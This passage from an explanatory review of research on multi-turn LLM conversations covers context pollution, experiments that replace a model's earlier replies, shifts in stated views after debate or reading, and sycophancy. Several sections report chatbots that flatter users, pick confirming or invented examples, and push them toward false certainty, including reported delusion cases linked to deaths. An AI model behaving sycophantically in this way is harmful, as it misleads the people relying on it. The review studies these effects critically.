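GPT-5, which judged the replies, normally saw the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies. It might have favoured new replies that resembled the earlier ones, which would bias the comparison towards replies written with the full history. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a judge that saw only the user's messages. For all four models, replies written without the earlier ones then did at least as well as replies written with them.

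That change supports the suspicion of bias, but it could also arise because a judge that can't see the earlier replies may not notice when a new reply misunderstands a phrase like "the second one". The true loss in quality from leaving out the replies could lie between the two results.

One of the researchers also scored 60 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 54 of them. The judge's choices therefore made sense to someone who knew the project, but this agreement doesn't show which of the two judges is closer to what the users would have preferred.

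### Context pollution

The bug carried over from UMAP code into t-SNE code is one case of context pollution. Huang and colleagues found others by looking for conversations in which the model's reply was much better when its earlier replies were removed, so these examples show how pollution happens but not how often it does.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had invented the names of some software components. The user said the code was wrong and showed the correct way to write it. GPT-5.2 agreed and changed the function names, but kept the invented component paths, which the user had not mentioned. When its earlier reply was removed from the input, it wrote the correct paths.

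In another case, a sharded maths problem concerned a man who cuts an 80-foot tree into planks. Qwen3-4B unnecessarily assumed that the trunk was a cylinder 10 inches across, calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet, and used that figure in every later step. Its final answer was $97.80 in earnings, instead of the correct $96. When given only the user's messages, it divided up the length of the tree and got $96.

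The error came from a miscalculated volume, although Huang and colleagues attribute it to the invented diameter. A cylinder of that size has a volume of 43.6 cubic feet. With correct arithmetic, the answer would have been $96 for any diameter, because the diameter affects the volume of the tree and the volume of each log equally and so cancels out. The assumption did harm by introducing an unnecessary calculation, whose result the later replies reused without checking.

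To estimate how common pollution is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 read conversations produced with the full history and flag the affected turns. They told it to ignore normal continuity and flag only clear harm, but it still had to judge the cause of an error from the text. Deleting the earlier replies at each flagged turn would be a better check.

### When earlier replies help

Whether a model can do without its earlier replies depends largely on what the user's messages contain. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) distinguishes self-contained messages from ones that refer back. Removing the model's replies is close to ideal when the user's messages contain the whole task, as in a sharded task, but it can reduce success to 0% when users refer to something the model wrote.

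Earlier replies can also help by repeating the user's requirements. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports a test with prepared conversations whose replies came from GPT-5.5. In one group of tasks, the user had mentioned a safety or compliance requirement that was easy to overlook, and good replies kept restating it. Deleting those replies eliminated the benefit of the prepared history. In another group, the user revised room assignments, dates or budgets several times, and the models' own summaries hurt performance because they preserved values that the user had since changed.

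One compromise is to keep only the beginning and end of each reply. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) found that this gave a better balance than keeping full replies or removing them entirely when the task was to notice contradictions between a user's requirements. The result is specific to that task, where the evidence is in the user's own messages.

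### Replacing replies in sharded tasks

Tasks with an automatic score avoid the need for a judge like GPT-5. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the six kinds of sharded task from Laban and colleagues, 627 tasks in all. They tested two models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5, and three older ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores fell by these amounts when the user revealed the task in pieces:

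| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

The newest models' scores dropped the least, but the drops were still considerable. Grok 4.5 scored highest when given each task whole, but its score dropped more than Luna's, so a higher score on whole tasks did not guarantee a smaller drop.

The researchers then replaced every model reply before the last in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages alone and had the same model write its last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. The gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

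To check whether the shorter input was responsible for the gain, Li and colleagues chose a subset of conversations before seeing the results and replaced each reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to the same length. On the 264 conversations that gave usable results, a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069 and the repeated version by 0.068, so shortening the input can't explain the gain. The repeated text is strange, though, and this control doesn't rule out that the replies' structure, rather than their content, affected the scores. Both gains look larger than 0.027, but the subset is small and its confidence intervals include that value.

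### Large changes that nearly cancel

An average of 0.027 could mean that the replies hardly matter. The results on the four kinds of task that a model either passes or fails show otherwise:

| | Right after replacement | Wrong after replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with original replies | 1,134 | 195 | 1,329 |
| Wrong with original replies | 303 | 292 | 595 |
| Total | 1,437 | 487 | 1,924 |

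Replacing the replies corrected 50.9% of the failures but turned 14.7% of the successes into failures. Successes were originally more than twice as common as failures, so the harm offset most of the benefit. In every 100 conversations, about 16 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, a net gain of about 6.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because identical inputs can produce different replies. Rerunning the unedited conversations would show how many.

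The effect varied even more between kinds of task. Replacement raised scores by 0.223 on Actions, where the model writes commands for apps, but lowered them by 0.133 on Code, where it writes Python functions. The published averages imply that scores fell by about 0.01 on average across the five kinds of task other than Actions, so the overall gain depends on Actions.

The effect on maths was small, whereas Şenol found gains of 10 to 29 points on sharded maths problems from the same collection. Şenol's models were mostly weaker, and they had to end each reply with either an answer or a fixed, easily repeated statement that they needed more information.

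### Why did Code and DeepSeek get worse?

DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 on average when its earlier replies were removed, while the other four models gained. Li and colleagues report this loss and the one on Code but don't explain either, so what follows is conjecture.

The average loss on Code and DeepSeek's average loss may be largely the same loss, since both averages include DeepSeek's results on Code. If every task and model counts equally, a fall of about 0.67 in DeepSeek's Code score would by itself produce the whole loss on Code and three-quarters of DeepSeek's loss.

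Earlier drafts may also be useful in programming. A model that has revised a function after each new detail has already combined most of the requirements, and needs only one more edit at the end. If each draft is replaced with "Acknowledged", the model has to collect the requirements from several messages and write the whole function at once.

The replacement word, "Acknowledged", could itself cause failures. The last message of a sharded task usually adds a detail without repeating the request, so a model that continues the pattern of earlier replies might acknowledge the detail and write no code. It would be easy to count how often this happens. Trying a different placeholder would show whether DeepSeek depends on its earlier replies or just responds badly to this word.

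### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which replies matter, using a method they call Turn Surgery. They replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged", kept the replies before it, and had the model answer the later user messages again. They did this for about six replies in each of 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than on the complete task.

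In 63.7% of these conversations, replacing at least one reply improved the final score. Two-thirds of those had more than one reply whose replacement helped, so the lower score often could not be traced to a single reply. Among the conversations scored as pass or fail, replacing a single reply turned failure into success in 48.4%. With each conversation counted equally, 31.5% of replacements improved the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

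These figures don't mean that harmful replies are three times as common as helpful ones. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, and a pass-or-fail score that is already zero can't get worse. All the harm in this test must therefore come from table descriptions and summaries, which have graded scores.

The 48.4% also reflects repeated attempts. Suppose that every rerun had a 10% chance of success whatever the researchers replaced. The chance of at least one success in six reruns would be

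1 − 0.9^6 = 0.47

or 47%. The 10% is invented, but it shows that even a small amount of luck could produce an impressive total. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, and 43 gave the same kind of result all three times, which pure luck would rarely do. But a repeatable improvement still doesn't prove that the original reply was misleading. In an unstable conversation, any change of wording might set the model on a better course. Replacing the same reply with a faithful paraphrase would test this.

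A reply's position poorly predicted its importance. Earlier replies were slightly more likely to do harm (a correlation of −0.14 between position and benefit), and the number of user messages still to come made almost no difference. A rule such as "delete everything but the latest reply" would therefore miss many of the replies that matter.

### Mixed evidence from inside the model

Li and colleagues looked for traces of these effects in the internal vectors of Qwen3-14B, whose weights are public. They compared the vectors at the end of each later user message before and after a replacement. The messages were identical, so any difference had to come from the changed history. They measured the distance between two vectors as one minus their cosine similarity, so vectors pointing in the same direction have a distance of 0.

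Within the same conversation, replacements that improved the answer changed these vectors slightly more than replacements that had no effect, by 0.003. Pooling all the replacements reversed the difference, because the two groups contained different mixtures of tasks.

Next, they replaced a reply and tried to reverse the resulting improvement by putting the vector from the original conversation back at the last user message. If that vector carried the harmful influence, the answer should have become worse again. On table descriptions, two sets of conversations gave somewhat similar patterns across the model's 40 layers, but the later set's results in the layers chosen in advance were compatible with no effect.

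The amount of attention the model gave to a reply also did not distinguish influential replies from the rest. Changes in attention to the earlier replies as a whole were informative only on Actions, and the overall change in the vectors was informative only on Code. A developer couldn't yet use any of these measurements to decide which replies to delete.

### How much of the loss comes from the replies

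Dividing the gain from replacement by the loss in sharded tasks gives a rough estimate. The figures without DeepSeek follow from the published averages.

| | Average loss in sharded tasks | Gain from replacing replies | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 0.186 | 0.027 | 15% |
| Without DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.180 | 0.071 | 40% |

Replacing all the replies therefore recovers a minority of the loss, even when we exclude the model that reacted badly. But this understates the harm the replies do, because replacing them also removes useful drafts and reminders. On the pass-or-fail tasks, someone who knew in advance which version of each conversation would succeed could reach 85%, compared with 69% with the original replies and 75% with all of them replaced. The 85% is inflated because some reruns succeed by luck, and nobody can know in advance which version will succeed. Huang and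 colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict when the full history would give a better reply, but it predicted this poorly, with an F1 score of 0.61 (1 would be perfect).

The content of the replies is unlikely to explain all of the remaining loss. When "Acknowledged" replaces each reply, the user's messages still contain all the facts, much like the bullet-point version that Laban and colleagues used. Their models kept about 95% of their original scores on the bullet points, whereas the five models here kept about 78% with the placeholder. The comparison is loose, since the models differ and the earlier study had discarded questions that didn't work as bullet points. Still, it suggests that either having to gather facts from separate messages or the placeholder itself lowers scores. Combining the same user messages into one, with no replies, would show how much of the remaining loss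 disappears.

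## How the model's stated views shift, and the user's part in it

In sharded tasks, researchers can score the final answer automatically because each task has a right answer. People also ask chat models questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a city should let artists perform without all the permits they need. A model's stated view is the position it gives when asked, and the term implies nothing about what the model believes inwardly. Questions with no agreed answer are useful to researchers because when a question has a right answer, a model's skill at the task gets mixed up with its consistency, as Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*.

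### Asking the same question twice

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured shifts in a model's stated views in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked the model a question, had it discuss or read something, and then asked the question again with the discussion or text still in its input.

In the debates, two models from different companies argued opposite sides of a question. In a variant, one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds, using a set technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, chosen because models disagreed about them.

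For the reading task, models received up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive political writing. For the research task, they searched the web for material about the same works and summarised what they found. The researchers then asked the models about 51 political issues, such as gun control.

They also measured the model's behaviour. After a debate, they asked the model what it would do in a given situation, for instance as a city official. After reading or research, they gave it a task to complete with simulated tools. GPT-5-mini judged which side the model's choice reflected. The table shows how often each measure changed.

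| Model | Debate: view | Debate: behaviour | Reading: view | Reading: behaviour | Research: view | Research: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
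| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

Debate changed far more views than reading did, though the questions also differed. GPT-5, Claude and Grok changed their views much less after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts.

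The researchers also varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude. Stated views changed in the first few rounds and then settled, while behaviour continued to change as the conversation grew longer. A user who checks only the model's stated views could therefore miss a later change in its behaviour.

### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Some answers may change by chance even if nothing happens between the two questions. If a model picks one side with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability

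2 × p × (1 − p)

At p = 93%, this is 13%, about the same as GPT-5's shift after reading. The main results do not include the obvious control, which is to ask the question twice with nothing in between.

The research task is a partial substitute. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its views after research, so its answers to these political questions must be fairly stable, and chance is a poor explanation for the 13.5% that changed after reading. By the same reasoning, chance could account for at most about 11 percentage points of Grok 4's 27.2%.

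Most models changed their behaviour about as often after research as after reading, even when their views changed much less after research. Both activities may affect actions equally, but the figures would look the same if tool choices varied from run to run anyway.

In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng argues that the shifts are systematic because they follow the politics of the text. (The article describes Grok 4 as "trained on" the conservative writing, but the writing was only in the model's input.) But the net movement was much smaller than the headline figures. GPT-5 initially took the conservative side on 21.6% of questions. That share rose by 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones, an average of 4.3 points in the direction of the text. If 13.5% of answers changed in total, about 9% moved towards the text's politics and about 5%, roughly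 a third of the changes, moved away from them.

The significance tests don't resolve this either, because neither compares the shifts with what would happen if the researchers merely repeated the question. One shows that some models shift more often than others, and the other compares persuasion techniques.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the debates, because two independent answers with the same probabilities differ at most half the time, while GPT-5 changed its view in 72.7% of conversations in which the other model relied on facts. But the choice of questions may have inflated this figure. A model that disagreed only because its first answer happened to be unusual would probably return to its usual answer whatever the other model argued.

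### A choice of two

The researchers told the models to choose one of two statements and not to hedge. This can exaggerate small shifts and hide large ones. If a model's support for a proposal falls from 55 to 45 on a scale of 0 to 100, a forced choice records a reversal. If support falls from 95 to 55, it records no change.

Geng and colleagues also used a 0-to-100 scale, on which 50 was neutral. After debates, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side, so its reversals were more than small movements across the middle. But the two measures can rank models differently. DeepSeek reversed its view more often than Claude (44.4% against 24.9%) but moved slightly less on the scale (18.0 points against 19.1).

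The measure of behaviour also forced answers into two categories. In one dilemma, artists have a permit to gather in a public square but none for loudspeakers or projections. One model, answering as the city official, would let them perform during the day, with a limit on volume and someone watching for safety problems. The judge had to classify this as either protecting free expression or enforcing the permit rules, and chose the first, although "compromise" would have described the answer better.

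In a task with simulated tools, a model staffing a border checkpoint refused entry to an applicant with no documents. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official who wanted looser controls might have done the same. Some changes in "behaviour" may therefore have little to do with political views.

### Is it wrong to change a view?

A change of view after a debate is not necessarily path dependence, because the other model may have raised a consideration that the first had overlooked. The moral dilemmas were meant to have several plausible options and no obviously correct answer, so a reasonable person could also change sides after hearing a good argument.

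A fairer test would give a model the best arguments for both sides and vary only their order, to see whether its final view depended on which side came first. *BeliefShift* (2026), a set of tests for models' views in long conversations, includes a part designed to distinguish when a model revises its view because of evidence from when it drifts under conversational pressure.

GPT-5 changed its view 72.7% of the time when the other model relied on facts and 64.4% of the time when that model cited respected people who agreed with it. GPT-OSS-120B changed its view between 22.8% and 24.4% of the time across all five persuasion techniques. If models responded mainly to the strength of the reasons, one might expect facts to have a larger advantage over endorsements. The comparison is imperfect, because a model told to rely on endorsements could still have added good arguments.

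A change in a model's stated view is harder to justify when the text it has read has little to do with the question. Geng and colleagues tested whether such changes depend on relevant content by masking the sentences most closely related to each political issue. Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases after reading the selected conservative texts, and the rate was still 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of the texts matters more than specific information about the issue.

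But the reverse test weakens that conclusion. When Grok 4 read only the 200 most relevant sentences, it also changed its view in 90% of cases, so either part of the material was enough. DeepSeek changed its view far less often, in 16.7% of cases with the full conservative texts, 6.7% with the relevant sentences masked and 13.3% with only those sentences. Each percentage is based on about 30 cases, so small differences mean little.

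The wording of the reading task may also have contributed. It asked the model to summarise parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document". A model that has just done this may keep to the document's spirit when it answers the next question. Telling it that the reading task was over and asking for its own assessment would show how much of the shift remained.

### A real user's history

The added material in these experiments came from other models or from books, but in most chats much of it comes from the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how this kind of chat history affects later answers. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, presented the work at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction.

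Researchers asked 38 students to use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, for anything they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had one continuous conversation, and these conversations averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave the conversations to several models and asked new questions.

One set of questions tested agreement using ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster had. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o made these judgements and matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

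The models received each user's history either as the full conversation or as a memory profile, a short description of the user based on that conversation. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without any history, and the estimated change in percentage points with each form of history.

| Model | No history | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
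| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

The profile, a short summary of the conversation, had a larger effect than the full conversation on three of the five models. Only the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Giving models the instruction with an empty profile would help to separate their effects.

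Some of the effect did not depend on the user. When the researchers supplied unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies increased by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For the first two models, this was close to the effect of the user's real conversation. Llama's figures are less reliable because long inputs often made it produce nonsense, and the researchers excluded 55% of its unrelated conversations and 38% of its real ones.

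The percentage changes in the table describe only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals, because the statistical model includes separate terms for men, liberals and liberal men. The estimated differences between groups were not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

The second set of questions tested whether models mirrored the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each described a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with the user's conversation in the input and once without it. The students rated from 1 to 4 how similar each answer was to their own political views.

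Adding the conversation made no clear difference on average, but its effect depended on whether the model could work out the user's politics from it. Jain and colleagues asked each model to guess the student's views and had the student rate the guess. The guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students with GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% with Claude. When the guess was very accurate, answers were closer to the student's views than when the model made no guess, by about 0.24 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.4 points for Claude.

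These are modest differences on a four-point scale. The same students rated both the guesses and the policy answers, so a generous rater would tend to score both highly. Still, models mirrored the user's political views only when the text revealed them, whereas they could become more agreeable after reading text that revealed nothing about the user.

### How the user feeds the frame

A model's reply also affects what the user writes next. If r_t is the latest reply and C_t is the input that produced it, the next user message u_(t+1) comes from a distribution

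p(u_(t+1) | C_t, r_t)

The model's framing can therefore return in the user's own words.

In the shop conversation, the model suggests a lighter mailing schedule. The owner then looks up how many customers opened recent emails, because that is the figure the plan needs, and pastes the result into the chat. The courier's records stay in another folder. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and the owner finds three weak signs of tiresome emails, each 1.5 times as probable if the emails are to blame. The odds on the emails become

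1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4

or 77%. One look at the delivery times, which are six times as probable if the deliveries are to blame, would reduce this to 36%. The model may weigh every fact it receives correctly and still favour the wrong cause, because the owner looked for facts in only one place.

People searched this way long before chatbots. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to work it out by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically propose a set that fit that idea, such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was that the numbers increase, so these sets fit it too, and the participant learned little from them. People search the web similarly, typing "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would bring up both sides.

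### A rational user with a selective source

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a user can go wrong in this loop without any bias of their own. The user tells the chatbot a hypothesis h*. An unbiased source would reply with an example d from the real world. A sycophantic one chooses an example that would be typical if h* were true:

d ~ p(d | h*)

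The user updates by Bayes' theorem but believes the example came from the real world. Batista and Griffiths prove that the probability of each hypothesis does not change on average, across the hypotheses users might state and the examples they might receive. Each individual user, however, becomes more and more certain of some hypothesis.

Suppose many shop owners start out thinking there is a 30% chance that emails are to blame and a 70% chance that deliveries are. After enough conversations of this kind, about 30% will be sure it was the emails and about 70% will be sure it was the deliveries. These proportions would be the same whichever explanation was true, because the examples depend only on what the owners said.

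Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a related model. A user starts out giving each answer to a yes/no question a 50% chance. In each round, she states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently assigns it. The chatbot then receives two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent it.

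Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so 12 more replies on one side than on the other are enough to take her from 50% to 99% certainty. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened about half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies misled users significantly more often than an impartial one.

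Banning invented facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. If the user states the false view, the chance that at least one of the two real facts supports it is

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

A sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements can still support the false view 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one.

Warning the user also helped only partly. In another version, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. She was misled far less often, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot still did some harm, while she could detect an extremely sycophantic one. Selected facts misled a warned user more than made-up ones did, probably because they look more like honest reporting.

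These results show that careful reasoning does not fully protect users from a selective source. They don't measure how often real users go wrong. The simulated user never consults a newspaper, a friend or a record, any of which could break the feedback loop between user and model.

### What happens to people

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of Wason's task. Each participant saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then supplied another set of numbers, and the participant guessed again, for three rounds in total. This time the rule was simply that all three numbers were even. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

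| How the chatbot chose numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as when it was told to confirm the participant's guess. Participants became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule. In a fifth group, where the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to choose, 11.8% found the rule. That fits the idea that the choice of examples does more harm than flattery, although differences this small could be chance.

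The strongest result is the contrast with random numbers, but more people left the random group before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. Contradicting the guess raised the discovery rate only from 8.4% to 14.1%, which was not statistically significant. The study shows how a chatbot can narrow a search, but the task took about five minutes, and participants had little at stake and no other way to check their guesses.

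In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model that researchers had modified either to affirm what the participants had done or not to. According to Batista and Griffiths, those who used the affirming version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment compared two versions of the model, so it can't show whether people would have done better without AI.

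Loops could also affect whole populations if models learn from text that people wrote under the influence of earlier models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the variety of concepts in users' messages in WildChat fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The drop could mean that models were narrowing people's ideas, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses, and either could change the mix of topics within days.

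### Reported delusions

Journalists have described users who came to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with chatbots. One, an accountant, became convinced he was trapped in a false universe. According to Chandra and colleagues, an organisation called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases by the time they wrote, and serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths.

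These reports are a good reason to study sycophancy, but they are weak evidence about ordinary use. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. People come forward because something went badly wrong, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. A case history also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. An ordinary mistake, such as misjudging why a shop's orders fell, is not a mild form of the same condition.

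### When advice pulls people back

The best evidence against a general spiral comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In their experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to revise a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or discussed the decision with a chatbot for a few minutes.

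The chatbot was sycophantic by several measures. On average, it gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet the discussions brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

A third group used a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. It brought people together less, which shows that sycophancy had some influence, but it did not push them further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

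For decisions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations as people moved closer together, which suggests that they were not merely anchoring on the chatbot's suggestion. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. For decisions that depend on personal preferences, such as how much to give away, nobody can say whether the change was an improvement.

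This result is compatible with the experiment on number rules. In that task, the chatbot contributed little except examples, and it chose unhelpful ones. In the decision tasks, it could also explain how to work out a probability or mention a risk that the participant had overlooked. The shop owner's case resembles both. At turn 3, a model could list many reasons why repeat orders fall, including late deliveries. But its only information about this shop is what the owner reports, so it depends on the owner to look beyond the emails.

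The discussions were short and each concerned a separate decision, so participants had little time to build a shared explanation and start relying on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about quick advice than about weeks-long projects. The chatbot moderated the choices of people who used AI at least weekly more than those of other participants, which goes against the idea that heavy use makes people more vulnerable.

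It is less clear whether users encourage sycophancy by rewarding it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), by contrast, participants rated an objective assistant lower on respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5). People may want courteous assistants, but not ones that agree with them even more than current ones do.

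### Does drift keep growing?

A loop that reinforces itself need not run on forever. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's behaviour drifted from a goal over a conversation. At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which also saw the conversation and the original goal. If q_t stands for the tested model's probabilities and p_t for GPT-4.1's, the drift is

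D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) × log[q_t(y) / p_t(y)]

which is 0 when the two models agree completely.

Three Llama and Qwen models rewrote text under fixed rules while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. They also played customers who wanted to buy something or change a flight. Drift fluctuated in both settings but did not grow steadily. Reminding the models of their goal lowered the level around which drift settled, from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model.

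Dongre and colleagues found that drift stayed within limits, and they explain this with a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has drifted too far. Their measurements don't establish that such a force exists. They point out that high values of D_t tend to be followed by a fall, but this is also true of any quantity that varies at random around a fixed average, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

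The conversations had only about ten turns, and they involved instructions rather than opinions. GPT-4.1 is also just another model, so a large and constant D_t may mean that the tested model writes differently from GPT-4.1 from the start. The levelling-off does agree with Geng and colleagues' persuasion experiments, where stated views moved early and then settled.

A model's stated view can stop shifting without returning to where it started. By turn 8 of the shop conversation, the owner and the model treat email fatigue as the cause, and they could continue to do so until turn 20 without drifting further. A measure of change from one turn to the next would show no problem in those twelve turns.

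## Ways to reopen earlier conclusions

The shop owner can reopen the question of why orders fell by changing what the model reads or how it works on the question. Developers can also train models to be less likely to stick with early answers.

### A new conversation with a restated brief

The owner can open a new conversation and describe the problem again, so the model has none of its earlier replies to build on. Laban and colleagues' bullet-point test suggests that this can work well. But the researchers had prepared a complete and neutral list, and the owner's list may be less complete or neutral because they have to write it after twenty turns of talking about emails.

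The result might be, "Our customers have email fatigue, so repeat orders have fallen. We're moving to a lighter mailing schedule. How else can we win people back?" This brief carries the old explanation into the new conversation and leaves out the delivery times. It may make matters worse, because it drops the "may be" from turn 3 and states the explanation as fact.

A more neutral brief would be, "Repeat orders fell in March. Delivery times doubled that month, and we send customers three emails a week. What could explain the fall, and how could we check?" Before sending a brief, the owner can ask whether someone who blamed the courier would accept every sentence in it. That person would object to the phrase "email fatigue" in the first brief. The owner may also need to switch off memory, which can bring the phrase back from earlier chats.

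### Resetting when the model becomes uncertain

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the restart. Their system measures how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. If P_i(v) is the probability of token v at position i in the reply, the entropy at that position is

H_i = −Σ_v P_i(v) log P_i(v)

which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The system averages this over the reply. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold since the previous reply, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single request. A fresh copy of the model, with no other history, answers that request, and the conversation continues from there.

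The researchers tested five models on five of the six kinds of sharded task from Laban and colleagues. These are averages over the five tasks, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | All at once | One shard per turn | With resets | Shards per reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 28.8 | 50.9 | 5 |
| Phi-4 | 64.6 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 29 |
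| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 74.1 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.6 | 56.2 | 77.0 | 38 |

Scores rose by 56.6% on average, but the resets counted in the last column may be too few to explain the whole gain. A question has about six shards, so GPT-4o reset roughly once in every eight or nine questions. On a pass-or-fail task, each reset can rescue at most one conversation, which limits the gain to about 12 points, but GPT-4o gained 23. The gains of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 also exceed this limit. The reset figures are averages across tasks, so some tasks may have had many more resets. But Khalid and colleagues also took the no-reset scores from the earlier study rather than rerunning those conversations, so some other difference between the two set-ups may have contributed.

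They also report that unreliability, the gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same question, fell by about 35%. However, they ran each question three times, whereas Laban and colleagues ran it ten times, and using fewer runs by itself lowers measured unreliability. If a model solves a pass-or-fail question half the time, the expected gap is about 98 points with ten runs and 60 with three, using standard percentile interpolation. Fewer runs also lower measured aptitude, so the reported 24.7% rise in aptitude may be an underestimate.

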